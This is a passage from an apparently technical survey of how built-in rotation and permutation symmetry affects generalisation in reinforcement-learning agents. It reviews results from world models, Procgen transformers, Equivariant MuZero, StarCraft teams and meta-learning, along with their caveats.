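| Point clouds, three dimensions | 1.00 | 17.2 (8.1–23.2) |
| Point clouds, also moved | 1.00 | 24.8 (19–157) |
| Recorded robot-arm movements | 1.00 | 11.4 |

These ratios need some care because, in the PushT run for which Wang lists absolute errors, the ordinary model was useless even at familiar orientations, with an error of 1.14. The three-dimensional comparison is more informative. The ordinary model's error rose from 0.31 to 5.28, while the equivariant model's stayed at 0.23. In the test with moved clouds, the equivariant model first subtracts the cloud's centre, which an ordinary model could also do.

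In another PushT test, the ordinary model still predicted the pusher's movement well at new orientations, with a relative error of 0.09, but its error for the block's direction rose from 0.77 to 2.33. The pusher's movement follows almost directly from the command, so a rule learned at one orientation extends to others, but the block's rotation has no such simple rule.

For the robot-arm test, Wang used 1,240 steps recorded over 40 episodes with a real arm, which mostly pointed down. At the original orientations, the two models' errors were almost equal, 0.003 for the equivariant model and 0.004 for the ordinary one. When Wang rotated the recordings in all directions by computer, the equivariant model's error did not change, but the ordinary model's error grew 11-fold. Rotating the recordings only about the vertical axis increased the ordinary model's error about sevenfold.

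### From prediction to control

A large prediction error need not cause an equally large control error, because the planner gets a new observation after each action. Wang ran 48 PushT tasks in their original and rotated forms with a planner that treated all directions alike. With the equivariant model, the block ended an average of 7.28° from the target angle at every orientation, and no task's error changed by more than 0.00005°. With the ordinary model, rotating the tasks increased the average error by 3.7° (95% confidence interval 1.5° to 6.0°).

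Wang repeated the test with a planner that limited sideways and forward movements separately, which breaks the exact guarantee. The equivariant model's average error still did not clearly change, but its error on individual tasks changed by up to 34°.

In three dimensions, over 200 pairs of tasks, the ordinary model's control error was 6.4% higher at unseen orientations, while the equivariant model's did not increase. The 6.4% increase is far smaller than the 17-fold increase in prediction error, so a ratio of prediction errors greatly overstates how much worse an agent will act. Wang makes no claim about success rates, because both models seldom got the block's position and angle right at the same time.

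### Accuracy at familiar orientations

The equivariant model had no advantage at the orientations it had trained on. This table shows relative errors in three dimensions for different numbers of training examples, over three runs.

| Training examples | Equivariant, any orientation | Ordinary, familiar | Ordinary, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 2.03 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.33 | 1.66 |
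| 512 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 3.15 |

With 512 examples, the equivariant model's error was a moderate 0.43 at all orientations, while the ordinary model's error at familiar orientations was half that. More examples from the same range of orientations did not reliably reduce the ordinary model's error at unseen ones. When Wang trained it for longer, its error at unseen orientations fell to about 0.6 with 2,048 examples, then rose again to 0.96 with 8,192 as it fitted the familiar orientations more closely.

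The equivariant model's weakness came partly from its design. In a test where two objects twisted each other, its layers could not represent the kind of multiplication that the twisting required. Its error was 0.30, compared with 0.07 for an ordinary network given the same information. Adding the missing operation removed about a quarter of this difference. At unseen orientations, however, the ordinary network's error grew about 12-fold, making it much less accurate than the equivariant model.

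### Rotated training data

The ordinary model in these comparisons had no information about the world's symmetry. In a simpler test, Wang supplied that information by rotating the model's training examples through all orientations. The ratio of its error at unseen orientations to its error at familiar ones then fell from 67 to 1.06 in two dimensions and from 951 to 1.46 in three. With enough examples, its average error at new orientations fell below that of the equivariant model. A designer who knows the symmetry and can rotate the data through the whole group can therefore get most of the benefit on rotated copies without a special network.

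The rotated data has to cover every orientation, however. When Wang rotated the data through only half the circle, the ratio in two dimensions was about 30, and it rose to 49 with 16 times as many examples and a much larger network. Rotated data also never made the ordinary model exactly symmetric. In a three-dimensional control test with 288 tasks, the ordinary model's error was 7% higher at unseen orientations (95% confidence interval 1% to 12%). Without rotated data it was 40% higher, while the equivariant model's error did not increase.

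Wang also tried averaging and canonicalisation with an ordinary network. Averaging over 60 rotations reduced the ratio to 1.16, but predictions took about 85 times as long. Canonicalisation added little computation and matched the equivariant network except near shapes with no clear standard orientation.

### Why a passed test is weak evidence about other tasks

If an exactly equivariant agent does worse on a rotated copy than on the original, and the difference is not noise, then either the code has a mistake or the environment is not symmetric. Equal scores are strong evidence that the code is correct and the environment is symmetric, provided they come from actually running the agent in the rotated environment. Siebenborn and colleagues ran this kind of test by making the real robot use its other arm, and Wang ran one in the PushT control test.

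Testing a model on rotated recordings checks only whether the code applies the symmetry correctly. Wang demonstrated this by adding a distortion along one fixed axis of the simulated world, which broke the symmetry. A rotated recording then no longer showed what would happen at the new orientation, so a model that matched it would have been wrong. The robot-arm test has the same limitation, because the arm never moved in the rotated positions.

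For the distorted world, Wang instead ran new simulations at each orientation, with five strengths of distortion and five amounts of data. The equivariant model had lower error at unseen orientations in 24 of the 25 combinations, and a longer test of the remaining combination ended in a near tie. None of the 25 differences was statistically significant on its own. The undistorted part of the simulated world also used the same kind of operations as the equivariant network, which made that part easier for the network to learn.

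Passing a rotation test reveals little about how an agent will handle other unseen tasks, because even an untrained equivariant network passes it. An ordinary agent must learn the symmetry from its data to pass, but that knowledge is about rotation, not new layouts.

Even a small change to a scene can fall outside the guarantee. *EquiBot* can follow a chair and a desk that turn together, but Yang and colleagues say it does not handle changes in the relative positions of objects. Wang found that a network that processes each object separately can handle objects that turn independently, as long as they do not interact. If they do, only turning the whole scene is certain to leave the error unchanged.

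## Does built-in symmetry help on new levels of the same game?

The guarantee of equal return almost never covers new levels from the training generator, because few of them are rotated copies of training levels. Built-in symmetry could still help indirectly, since what a network learns about a corner in one orientation carries over to that corner in every orientation. The main tests of this idea used the agents Symmetry-Invariant Transformer and Equivariant MuZero.

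### Attention on a grid

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches. From the pixels of each patch i it computes three lists of numbers, called the query qᵢ, the key kᵢ and the value vᵢ. An *attention layer* then computes a score for every pair of patches,

sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d,

where d is the length of the lists. It converts the scores for patch i into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average the values of all the patches. The result is the new description of patch i.

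This formula does not use the patches' positions, so shuffling the patches only shuffles the outputs. That is too much symmetry for a maze, because a shuffled maze may have no route to the goal. Most vision transformers therefore add a position code to each patch, but this also removes the rotation symmetry.

Weissenbacher and colleagues left out the position codes and made attention depend on the distance between patches. In their gridworld version, the layer replaces each query with a weighted sum of all the queries,

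q̃ᵢ = Σⱼ θ(dᵢⱼ) qⱼ,

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between patches i and j, and θ is a weight that training sets separately for each distance. Keys and values get the same treatment. A three-by-three grid has 81 ordered pairs of patches but only six distances (0, 1, √2, 2, √5 and √8), so six weights serve all 81 pairs. A quarter-turn moves the patches without changing any distance. Each pair keeps its weight, and the outputs move with the patches.

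Mirror images also preserve distances, but they swap left and right. If a game has the actions "turn left" and "turn right", a network that cannot tell a picture from its mirror image cannot choose between them. To keep rotations and break flips, the researchers added up scores around triangles:

rᵢⱼ = Θ₁sᵢⱼ + Θ₂sⱼₖ + Θ₃sₖᵢ.

The third patch, k, is reached by going from i to j, turning right and stepping to the nearest patch. The weights Θ depend only on the triangle's angles.

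Suppose i is directly below j. The path from i to j goes up, so a right turn at j leads to k, on the right of j. After a clockwise quarter-turn, the path goes right and a right turn leads down, so k is below j, where the rotation moved the old k. After a left-to-right flip, i is still below j and the old k is to the left of j, but the rule still selects the patch on the right, so the layer computes a different score for the mirror image.

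The network also has a "token", a patch with no place in the picture, which gathers information from all the other patches. Rotating the picture does not move the token, so a network that passes on only the token is invariant. A network that passes on the patches is equivariant, because their descriptions move with the picture. Weissenbacher and colleagues built both versions and a third that combines them. Their symmetry guarantee covers these internal descriptions but not the final choice of move.

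Turning a whole picture moves the patches and also turns the pixels inside each one, so the transformer uses symmetric attention twice, locally between pixels and globally between patches. This could again create too much symmetry. If the network processed each patch separately and invariantly, turning one patch on its own would not change the output, even if that moved a wall from the agent's left to its right. The researchers avoided this by letting each local window extend over neighbouring patches, so that only a rotation of the whole picture is an exact symmetry. After training on the Procgen game CaveFlyer, the invariant network's internal descriptions of a frame and its rotated versions were nearly identical, while those of flipped frames differed.

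### Crossing lava

In LavaCrossing, the agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into rivers of lava, and harder boards have more rivers. Weissenbacher and colleagues trained agents on easy and medium boards for 20 million steps. The table gives average rewards over 200 test episodes for a small convolutional network, an ordinary vision transformer, the invariant transformer, and a version of it without local attention.

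| Test | Convolutional | Ordinary transformer | Invariant | Invariant, global only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (as in training) | 0.96 | 0.23 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Medium (as in training) | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.59 |
| Hard | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.03 |
| Rotated views | 0.00 | 0.15 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Goal in another corner | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Goal anywhere | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

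The gain on rotated views is very large, as the theory predicts. The researchers describe this test as rotating the observations. The correct action then stays the same if the controls keep their old effects, or if "left" and "forward" are relative to the way the agent is facing, which is visible in the picture. In either case an *invariant* network can help, even though an invariant policy for the small maze can do no better than chance on the first move.

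On hard boards, the invariant transformer scored 0.08 lower than the convolutional network. With 200 episodes and such variable rewards, that difference could easily be chance, so this test gives no sign that symmetry helped. Removing local attention left the score on rotated views at 0.91 but reduced the score on hard boards from 0.46 to 0.03. Crossing several rivers therefore depended on local attention, and rotation symmetry alone was not enough.

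The gain with the goal in another corner is harder to interpret. The researchers say they varied the starting position as well as the goal. If the agent always starts in the corner opposite the goal, moving both to the other two corners gives a rotated version of a possible training board, which the symmetry covers. A smaller version with one global layer instead of two scored 0.90 for moved goals and 0.91 for rotated views, which fits this explanation. The main version's drop from 0.91 to 0.71 fits less well. When the goal could be anywhere, the main version scored only 0.24.

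### Four Procgen games

Weissenbacher and colleagues tested new levels more directly, using four Procgen games. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps and tested them on 20 other levels. They used DrAC, an extension of PPO that also trains the agent to respond consistently to altered images, in this case randomly cropped ones.

The table shows scores on new levels, averaged over four runs. A score of 100% is the highest possible return, and 0% is the return of the blind policy that Cobbe and colleagues used to calibrate Procgen. The symmetric convolutional network is equivariant to rotations and reflections. The large network's scores come from an earlier study.

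| Game | Small CNN | Symmetric CNN | Invariant transformer | Equivariant transformer | Combined transformer | Large CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaveFlyer | 4.0% | 13.4% | 59.7% | 4.6% | 34.5% | 18.0% |
| StarPilot | 36.3% | 28.1% | 31.3% | 38.4% | 42.2% | 44.6% |
| FruitBot | 70.8% | 64.0% | 69.8% | 68.9% | 76.0% | 85.8% |
| Chaser | 10.6% | 13.6% | 35.6% | 50.1% | 54.0% | 44.6% |
| Average | 30.4% | 29.8% | 49.1% | 40.5% | 51.7% | 48.2% |
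| Weights | 79,000 | 71,000 | 66,000 | about 70,000 | about 70,000 | 620,000 |

The invariant transformer's average across the four games is 18.7 points higher than the small convolutional network's, but most of the gain comes from CaveFlyer. The transformer leads by 55.7 points on CaveFlyer and 25.0 on Chaser, and trails by 5.0 on StarPilot and 1.0 on FruitBot. Without CaveFlyer, its average lead falls to 6.3 points, all of which comes from Chaser.

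The small convolutional network hardly learned to play CaveFlyer. Its score of 4.0% corresponds to a return of about 3.8 on Procgen's easy scale, compared with 3.5 for the blind policy and 8.6 for the invariant transformer. The transformer may therefore have transferred better to new levels, learned the game better, or both. Separating these explanations would require the returns on CaveFlyer's training levels, but the researchers plot training scores only as an average over the four games. The table also gives no spread between runs, and 20 test levels is a small sample. The CaveFlyer gap is large enough that it is unlikely to be chance, but the five-point loss in StarPilot might be.

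### Is Chaser symmetric?

The two studies seem to disagree about Chaser, a game in which the player collects orbs in a maze while avoiding enemies. Deac and colleagues treat it as symmetric under 90-degree rotations, whereas Weissenbacher and colleagues list it among the games that "are not rotation invariant". They differ mostly over what happens to the actions when the picture is rotated.

Cobbe and colleagues describe CaveFlyer's controls as similar to those of the arcade game *Asteroids*. The ship rotates and moves forwards or backwards along its own axis. If the whole cave turns with the ship in it, the correct button stays the same, so the best policy is invariant. Chaser resembles *Ms. Pac-Man*, where the player moves up, down, left or right on the screen. The correct move turns with the picture, as in the small maze, so the best policy is equivariant rather than invariant.

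Both games fit the definition of a group-invariant decision process. In CaveFlyer, the transformation leaves each action unchanged (ga = a), while in Chaser a rotation exchanges the moves. Procgen's method for generating Chaser levels is also compatible with the symmetry, because none of its steps requires a preferred direction. It builds a random maze, removes the dead ends and puts three large stars in different quadrants.

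The scores fit this distinction. In CaveFlyer the invariant transformer scored 59.7% and the equivariant one 4.6%, but in Chaser the equivariant transformer scored 50.1% and the invariant one 35.6%. The two networks have the same kind of attention and about the same number of weights, so this reversal is some of the study's best evidence that the choice of symmetry matters. It is not conclusive, because the networks also pass on different amounts of information about where things are.

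Invariance only forces the network to give the same answer to exact rotated copies of a picture. If the picture contains something that always stands upright, rotating the situation in the game does not produce a rotated picture, and the network can use the upright object to detect which way is up. The player's figure in Chaser may be such an object, which would explain how the invariant transformer could play the game. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues, 2025) lists rotation as "free" in CaveFlyer and absent in Chaser, which appears to describe how the figure moves on the screen.

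StarPilot and FruitBot have no such symmetry. Both games scroll in a fixed direction, so rotating the picture changes what the player should do, and swapping the moves cannot correct for this. The combined transformer still beat the small convolutional network by 5.9 points in StarPilot and 5.2 in FruitBot. Rotation symmetry probably did not cause those gains, so some of the transformer's advantage in the other two games may also have another cause.

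### Attention, size and tuning

Attention alone did not produce the gain. An ordinary vision transformer with 216,000 weights averaged 5.9% on the four games and scored slightly below the blind policy in CaveFlyer. The ninefold improvement that Weissenbacher and colleagues report for Procgen is relative to this ordinary transformer. They gave both kinds of transformer the same limited search for good training settings, but say that ordinary vision transformers need different settings from convolutional networks and that an extensive search would have taken too much computation. A better-tuned ordinary transformer might have scored higher.

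Rotation symmetry by itself did not produce the gain either. The symmetric convolutional network averaged 29.8%, about the same as the ordinary one, and a version with twice as many weights averaged 32.2%. Both did better than the ordinary network in CaveFlyer and Chaser but worse in StarPilot and FruitBot, which is consistent with symmetry helping only in games that have it and hurting in others. But the gains were much smaller than the invariant transformer's. In CaveFlyer, the larger symmetric network scored 17.7%, less than a third of the transformer's score.

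A direct test would keep the transformer's local and global attention and remove only the weight sharing. The closest experiment in the study uses CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs to be sorted into ten classes. A transformer with no information about position classified 56% of them correctly, one with position codes 76%, and one with distance-based weights 80%. So distance-based weights can do better than position codes, though the gain here was only four points. The task also involves no actions, and the experiment used mirror symmetry instead of rotation.

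The training settings also differed. The researchers updated the transformers on batches of 96 examples and passed over each set of experience twice, whereas the published settings for the convolutional network use batches of 8 and three passes. They report that three passes also worked well but that the batch size needed tuning.

Size complicates the comparison with the large convolutional network, which has nine times as many weights and averages 48.2%. It is essentially the small network with more channels, and it scores 17.8 points higher, a gain almost as large as the invariant transformer's. The symmetric design achieves a similar average with far fewer weights, but the researchers' implementation was two to five times slower than an ordinary transformer of similar size.

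The large network was also trained differently. Its scores come from *Automatic Data Augmentation for Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which introduced UCB-DrAC, a method that chooses among several image alterations during training. Because rotation is one of the options, Weissenbacher and colleagues conclude from CaveFlyer that their network works better than training on rotated images. This evidence is indirect, since the method may have spent much of its training on other alterations. On average, however, UCB-DrAC did about as well as always using the best alteration for each game, so rotation alone would be unlikely to do much better.

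### Averaging over position

The small convolutional network has another handicap, unrelated to rotation. It reduces each 64-by-64 picture to 16 maps of eight by eight numbers and then *flattens* them, treating all 1,024 numbers as separate inputs to a layer of 64 units. This layer uses about 65,600 of the network's 79,400 weights, leaving fewer than 14,000 for processing the picture. The invariant transformer passes on only its token, so it does not need such a layer.

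Trumpp and colleagues found that flattening is harmful in larger networks too. They became interested when a programming mistake shrank the layer that follows flattening to a tiny fraction of its size and the agent still performed well. They then replaced flattening in IMPALA-CNN, the usual convolutional network for Procgen, with *global average pooling*, which reduces each map to its average.

In a version with twice the usual number of channels, flattening gives 64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 numbers. Connecting them to 256 units takes about a million weights, or 73% of the network's 1.44 million. Pooling leaves only 64 numbers, so the connections take about 16,000 weights and the whole network has 409,000.

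The researchers trained PPO agents on all 16 Procgen games, with five runs of each. In the easy setting, their largest pooled network scored 17% higher on new levels than IMPALA-CNN, with 35% fewer weights. The two networks scored similarly on the training levels, so most of that gain came from better transfer to new levels. In the hard setting, with 1,000 training levels and 100 million steps, the pooled network also scored higher on the training levels.

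Pooling makes the network less dependent on position, and so closer to invariant under shifts. When the player and a nearby fish both move ten pixels to the right, the fish is still in the same direction and the best action is usually the same. Invariance is therefore the right property here, as it is for rotation in CaveFlyer. It is only approximate, because the edges of the picture and the way the network shrinks it still provide some information about position.

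Trumpp and colleagues measured this dependence in the game BigFish by shifting all the characters by the same amount over a fixed background and adding up the changes in the action probabilities. The original network's probabilities changed substantially, while the pooled network's stayed fairly stable. Taking the maximum of each map reduced the changes less than taking the average did, even though both leave equally few numbers.

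Pooling also helped most in games where the player moves around a fixed screen, which is where shifts matter most. In games such as CoinRun and Ninja, the view follows the player, so the player stays in the same place on the screen. The original network did better in these two games early in training on the easy setting, though its advantage was smaller on the hard setting.

This pattern supports an explanation based on shift symmetry, but pooling also removes most of the weights in one layer and may make the earlier layers easier to train. The researchers consider both explanations plausible. SoftMoE, an existing method that also avoids flattening, improved the original network too, though by less.

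Pooling may explain some of the Symmetry-Invariant Transformer's advantage in Chaser, where the player moves around a fixed screen. It is less likely to explain the advantage in CaveFlyer, where the view follows the ship. Neither study compares the transformer with a pooled convolutional network of the same size. That comparison would show how much of the gain remains when both networks depend less on position.

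### Sixteen games, Atari and a walking robot

Weissenbacher and colleagues say they chose the four games in the transformer study from those in which DrAC is very successful. They also ran a smaller combined transformer, with 41,000 weights, on all 16 Procgen games for 18 million steps, and compared it with a convolutional network with 40,000 weights. The transformer had the higher average on new levels over four runs. Both networks failed to make progress in several games, which lowered their overall scores.

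BossFight was one of the failures. A convolutional network does start to learn BossFight when it has more layers, so the small networks were too weak for it. The 16-game average is better evidence of a general advantage than the four-game table, but the networks it compares are much smaller than Procgen normally requires.

The remaining experiments, which used the same task for training and testing, are the basis for the remark that performance in this setting seemed comparable to that of convolutional networks. In the Atari 100k benchmark, an agent has only 100,000 actions, or about two hours of play, to learn a game. The table shows results, averaged over three runs, for the combined transformer and a convolutional network with almost three times as many weights.

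| Game | Convolutional | Combined transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 344 | 366.3 |
| Breakout | 4.3 | 4.97 |
| Pong | −19.07 | −20.04 |

The differences are small and go in both directions. In Pong, where the lowest possible score is −21, both agents lost almost every point, so we can learn little from that comparison.

In two other Atari games, Kung-Fu Master and Ms. Pac-Man, the researchers put the transformer into an existing agent with a world model. The modified agent reached its best score early, after about 40,000 actions, but finished with a lower score than the original. The agent's settings suited its original convolutional network, and the researchers had not adjusted them for the transformer. When they trained a simulated two-legged body to walk, the combined transformer did about as well as an ordinary vision transformer with more than a million weights.

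Results on familiar LavaCrossing boards were similarly mixed. The invariant transformer matched the convolutional network on easy boards and beat it by 0.15 on medium ones. "Comparable" is a fair description of these results as a group, but they include a few gains and at least one loss.

### Equivariant MuZero on new mazes

Equivariant MuZero offers a cleaner test because it separates rotated copies of training levels from other new levels. Deac and colleagues trained agents on a set of mazes, then tested them on the same mazes with new starting positions, on the three rotated versions of each maze, and on different mazes that were not rotated copies of any training maze. The symmetry guarantee does not cover this last set, so any gain there has to be indirect.

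The first game was MiniPacman, with only five training mazes of 14 by 14 cells. Over three runs, Equivariant MuZero earned the same average reward on the rotated mazes as on the originals, as expected from the proof. Its scores also stayed high on the different mazes. Standard MuZero did much worse on both the rotated and the different mazes than on its training mazes. The paper presents these results as learning curves, without a table of scores.

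They then replaced one symmetric part at a time with an ordinary one. Replacing the policy network made no significant difference, even though the agent lost its exact guarantee. The tree search may have compensated, since it also relies on predicted rewards and values, which still respected the symmetry. Replacing the encoder reduced the agent's performance to the level of standard MuZero.

The encoder result is also evidence that Equivariant MuZero's advantage does not come simply from the extra computation of processing four internal descriptions of the maze instead of one. The version with an ordinary encoder kept the symmetric transition network but gained nothing from it. The improvement depended on the four descriptions coming from four rotated views of the same maze. This does not fully separate the effect of symmetry from that of averaging several views, which can reduce errors in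 any network.

The differences between the agents diminished when Deac and colleagues trained them on 100 or more mazes instead of five, as one would expect if symmetry mainly replaces experience. An agent trained on five mazes sees only a few examples of each kind of junction, but a symmetric network can use every example in four orientations. A hundred mazes probably contain most junctions in most orientations already.

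The second game was Chaser, with 500 training mazes, larger and more detailed pictures, and a more complicated set of actions. Because of those actions, the researchers used an ordinary policy network and made only the other parts symmetric. This agent still consistently outperformed standard MuZero. The researchers suggest that the rotated mazes were probably not much easier for it than any other new maze, so the gain in Chaser did not depend on exact copies.

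Chaser is the best-supported case of a benefit on new Procgen levels, because two very different designs, one of them the equivariant transformer, improved on their ordinary counterparts there. The symmetric convolutional network gained only three to five points in the same game, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the rest of the agent. The number of levels at which the benefit fades also depends on the game. In MiniPacman, the advantage shrank with 100 small mazes, but in Chaser it was still present with 500 levels.

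## Does it help when the objects, the team or the whole environment changes?

New levels of a game keep the same controls and kinds of object, but an agent may also face extra teammates, rewired sensors, new actions or a different environment. Rotation symmetry has little bearing on most of these changes. However, several of them involve lists of similar parts, such as robots or sensors, whose order usually has no meaning.

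### A fourth robot

Suppose three delivery robots need a place to meet, and a network chooses it from a list of their positions. The list can be in any of six orders, and the network should choose the same place for all of them. This property is called *permutation invariance*. If the network instead outputs a move for each robot, reordering the robots should reorder the moves in the same way, which is called *permutation equivariance*. The robots can differ from each other, as long as each entry in the list also describes its robot.

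Reorderings form a group, just as rotations do, so the earlier result about equal returns applies to them too. An ordinary network has separate weights for the first, second and third entries, and has to learn from experience that their order is irrelevant. A common alternative applies one function to every member and adds the results:

decision = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + φ(x₃)),

where φ and ρ are ordinary networks. The sum is the same in any order. This network also accepts a fourth robot without any new weights, because it can simply add φ(x₄).

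The answer may still be wrong. Suppose the robots stand 2, 4 and 9 metres along a corridor and should meet at their average position, 5 metres. If every training task has three robots, φ can pass on each position unchanged and ρ can divide the sum by three, giving 15 / 3 = 5. If a fourth robot then joins at 5 metres, the average is still 5, but the network computes 20 / 3, or about 6.7.

Averaging instead of adding would fix this example, but an average discards the number of robots, so the network could not detect whether enough had arrived to lift a heavy crate. More generally, reordering a team never changes its size. A team of four is therefore outside the orbit of every team of three, and the symmetry gives no guarantee about how well the larger team will perform.

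### Shuffled sensors

Tang and Ha (2021), in *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, built an agent whose inputs can arrive in any order. Each input is one sensor reading or one small patch of the screen, and goes to its own copy of a small network. The copies share their weights. For each input i they produce a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, which an attention layer combines. With three inputs and one query q, the output is

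σ(qk₁)v₁ + σ(qk₂)v₂ + σ(qk₃)v₃,

where σ converts each score into a weight. If the weights are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 and the values are 10, −5 and 2, the output is 5 − 1 + 0.6 = 4.6, whatever the order of the inputs. In the Symmetry-Invariant Transformer each patch has its own query, so the outputs move with the patches. Here the queries are fixed, so the output does not change at all.

The agent still has to work out which reading is which, from how each reading changes over time and from its own previous action. On a legged robot, for example, many joints have similar ranges of movement, but only some respond to a given command. The agent receives no reward at test time and its weights do not change, so the test is zero-shot.

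The table shows average scores on two simulated tasks, swinging a pole upright on a cart and walking on four legs. All the held-out tasks here only reorder the training inputs, so they fit the assumed symmetry exactly.

| Task | Ordinary | Ordinary, shuffled | Symmetric, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 593 | 38 | 471 |
| Four-legged walking | 2,700 | 232 | 2,576 |

The symmetric agent scored 472 on the pole task without shuffling, so reordering did not lower its score. But it scored about 20% lower than the ordinary agent on the original task. Tang and Ha attribute this to the time the symmetric agent needs at the start of each episode to identify its sensors. In a car-racing game seen from above, their agent scored 801 on the original track, compared with 901 for an existing agent.

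Position matters more when the inputs are pieces of a picture. In the video game Pong, the agent learned by imitating an ordinary player and achieved the perfect score of 21 when the screen was shuffled into a new arrangement that stayed fixed. When Tang and Ha reshuffled the screen during play, its score fell to 18 with a reshuffle every 500 steps, −2 with one every 200, and −20, almost the lowest possible, with one every 50. The racing agent was much less sensitive and still scored 732 with a reshuffle every 25 steps.

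Weissenbacher and colleagues object that permutation invariance does not work in many environments, because a network that ignores the order of the patches in a single frame cannot distinguish a maze from its shuffled version. Tang and Ha's agent has more information, since it also receives the recent changes in each patch.

Tang and Ha also tested changes that are not reorderings. They gave their symmetric pole agent five extra inputs, and it scored 471 when these were copies of the original five and 461 when they were random noise. An ordinary network trained with ten inputs fell from 593 to 137 when noise replaced half of them. But to get the symmetric agent's scores, Tang and Ha had to halve the output of its attention layer by hand, because the layer was adding twice as many terms. This is the same problem as with the fourth robot.

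In the racing game, the grass was replaced with four different background images. The symmetric agent scored between 171 and 661, while the existing agent scored below zero on all four. Combining the existing agent with a method designed for changes in appearance gave better results than the symmetric agent on one background, similar results on another and worse results on two. A new background does not reorder the inputs, so any benefit from the symmetry must be indirect. The symmetric agent's higher scores over the existing agent could also come from its extra attention layer, since no comparison agent had a similar layer without the symmetry.

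### Larger teams

A team can have both permutation symmetry and rotation symmetry. McClellan, Haghani and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning via Equivariance*, tested both in battles in the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with five units of random types on each side. An ordinary *graph network* treats every unit as a point, uses the same small network to compute a message between each pair, and adds up the messages each unit receives. It therefore has permutation symmetry but not rotation symmetry.

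The equivariant version has both. If uᵢ is the position of unit i relative to the centre of the map, each layer computes

new uᵢ = aᵢuᵢ + C Σ bᵢⱼ(uᵢ − uⱼ),

where C is a constant and the sum runs over the other units. The numbers aᵢ and bᵢⱼ come from small networks that use distances and unit descriptions, which rotation does not change. Turning the map turns every uᵢ and every difference uᵢ − uⱼ, so the output, which sets the unit's movement, turns too.

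An earlier design fixed aᵢ at 1, which made exploration difficult. Before training, a unit's average move was roughly equal to its position, so units tended to move away from the centre. In the researchers' example, a unit that starts two steps to the right of its goal at first has a 2% chance of moving left. If each move covers a quarter of a step, the chance of reaching the goal in eight moves is about one in 35 million. Making aᵢ a learned number that averages about zero at the start removes this bias.

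McClellan and colleagues trained teams of five units that always started on the left of the map. They tested these teams starting from the right, then tested teams of seven starting from both sides. The table gives the percentage of battles won.

| Race and network | 5 units, left (training) | 5 units, right | 7 units, left | 7 units, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, equivariant | 57 | 55 | 36 | 35 |
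| Terran, graph | 51 | 11 | 38 | 10 |
| Protoss, equivariant | 59 | 56 | 43 | 42 |
| Protoss, graph | 50 | 14 | 42 | 21 |
| Zerg, equivariant | 35 | 32 | 21 | 16 |
| Zerg, graph | 40 | 7 | 32 | 5 |

Starting on the right is a transformed copy of starting on the left, and the equivariant teams did almost equally well from both sides. The graph network's permutation symmetry did not help with the change of side.

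Neither symmetry covers the addition of two units. On the familiar side, the equivariant network's win rate fell by 14 to 21 percentage points, while the graph network's fell by 8 to 13, and the equivariant network lost its advantage in two of the three races. It still won about as often from the right as from the left, though this was less clear with Zerg. The rotation guarantee still held for the larger team, but it only made the two sides equally difficult.

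In another test, the networks trained with five units starting in all directions and then controlled teams of four to eight. The equivariant network won more often than the graph network at every team size. With eight units, its win rate fell from 69% to 54% for Terran, from 62% to 37% for Protoss and from 36% to 18% for Zerg. The graph network's wins fell by a similar proportion, so the equivariant network's lead with larger teams seems to come mainly from learning the five-unit game better. Without networks trained on eight units for comparison, we cannot tell how much of the decline comes from poor coordination rather than harder battles.

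### Symmetry in the learning rule

An agent with unfamiliar controls may have to try them to learn what they do. Kirsch, Flennerhag and colleagues therefore built symmetry into the way an agent learns (*Introducing Symmetries to Black Box Meta Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). In their tests, the agent learns from rewards in the new environment, so the tests are not zero-shot.

The comparison agent, MetaRNN, is a network with a memory that receives every observation, action and reward. Training over many simulated lifetimes sets its weights. At test time the weights stay fixed, and the agent learns only by changing its memory. If the first of two slot machines pays best in every training environment, MetaRNN can learn to play the first machine regardless of the rewards it receives. It will then fail if the second machine is better at test time.

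The symmetric agent, SymLA, replaces each connection between an input and an output with a small network that has its own memory. All the small networks share the same weights and start with random memories, so the learning rule cannot favour the first machine in advance and has to use the rewards. The researchers add a machine by adding more copies of the small network.

SymLA could handle new numbers of machines if its training was varied enough. After training with eight machines, its average regret over 100 plays with 12 machines was 17, the same as after training with 12. Training with only two machines produced a more specialised rule that transferred less well, although the network could still run with the extra machines.

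Kirsch and colleagues also shuffled the observations and actions in three standard control tasks, including CartPole. SymLA did as well as before, while MetaRNN failed. The symmetry built into SymLA covers this kind of shuffling.

Symmetry also helped when the rewards were swapped in a gridworld where a heart had been worth +1 and a trap −1. This is equivalent to swapping the two input channels that show hearts and traps. After the swap, MetaRNN kept collecting hearts and lost points, while SymLA worked out which object to collect. With the original rewards, MetaRNN collected hearts from the start, but SymLA still had to work out which object to collect. Its symmetry prevented it from storing the fact that hearts were good, even though this was useful in every training environment.

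The most ambitious test went from a gridworld to CartPole, two environments that no reordering could relate. SymLA's learning rule worked in the new environment and MetaRNN's did not. Besides using symmetry, the researchers mixed the observations with a new random formula in each training lifetime, because gridworld observations contain only zeros and ones while CartPole's vary continuously. They say this mismatch would otherwise have prevented transfer. SymLA is about 256 times slower than MetaRNN when it has as many small networks as MetaRNN has weights, though fewer networks may be enough.

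### Reusing robot skills

An agent can also carry over movements it has already learned and train only the part that chooses between them. Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, had simulated robots learn a range of *skills* before giving them a task. A vector z selects the skill, and the robot earns an artificial reward for each step from state s to state s′:

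r = (φ(s′) − φ(s)) · z,

where φ is a learned description of the state that turns with the robot. If the description changes by (3, 1) and z is (1, 0), the reward is 3. After an anticlockwise quarter-turn, the two vectors are (−1, 3) and (0, 1), and the reward is still 3. Turning z therefore turns the skill, so a skill for walking east becomes one for walking north.

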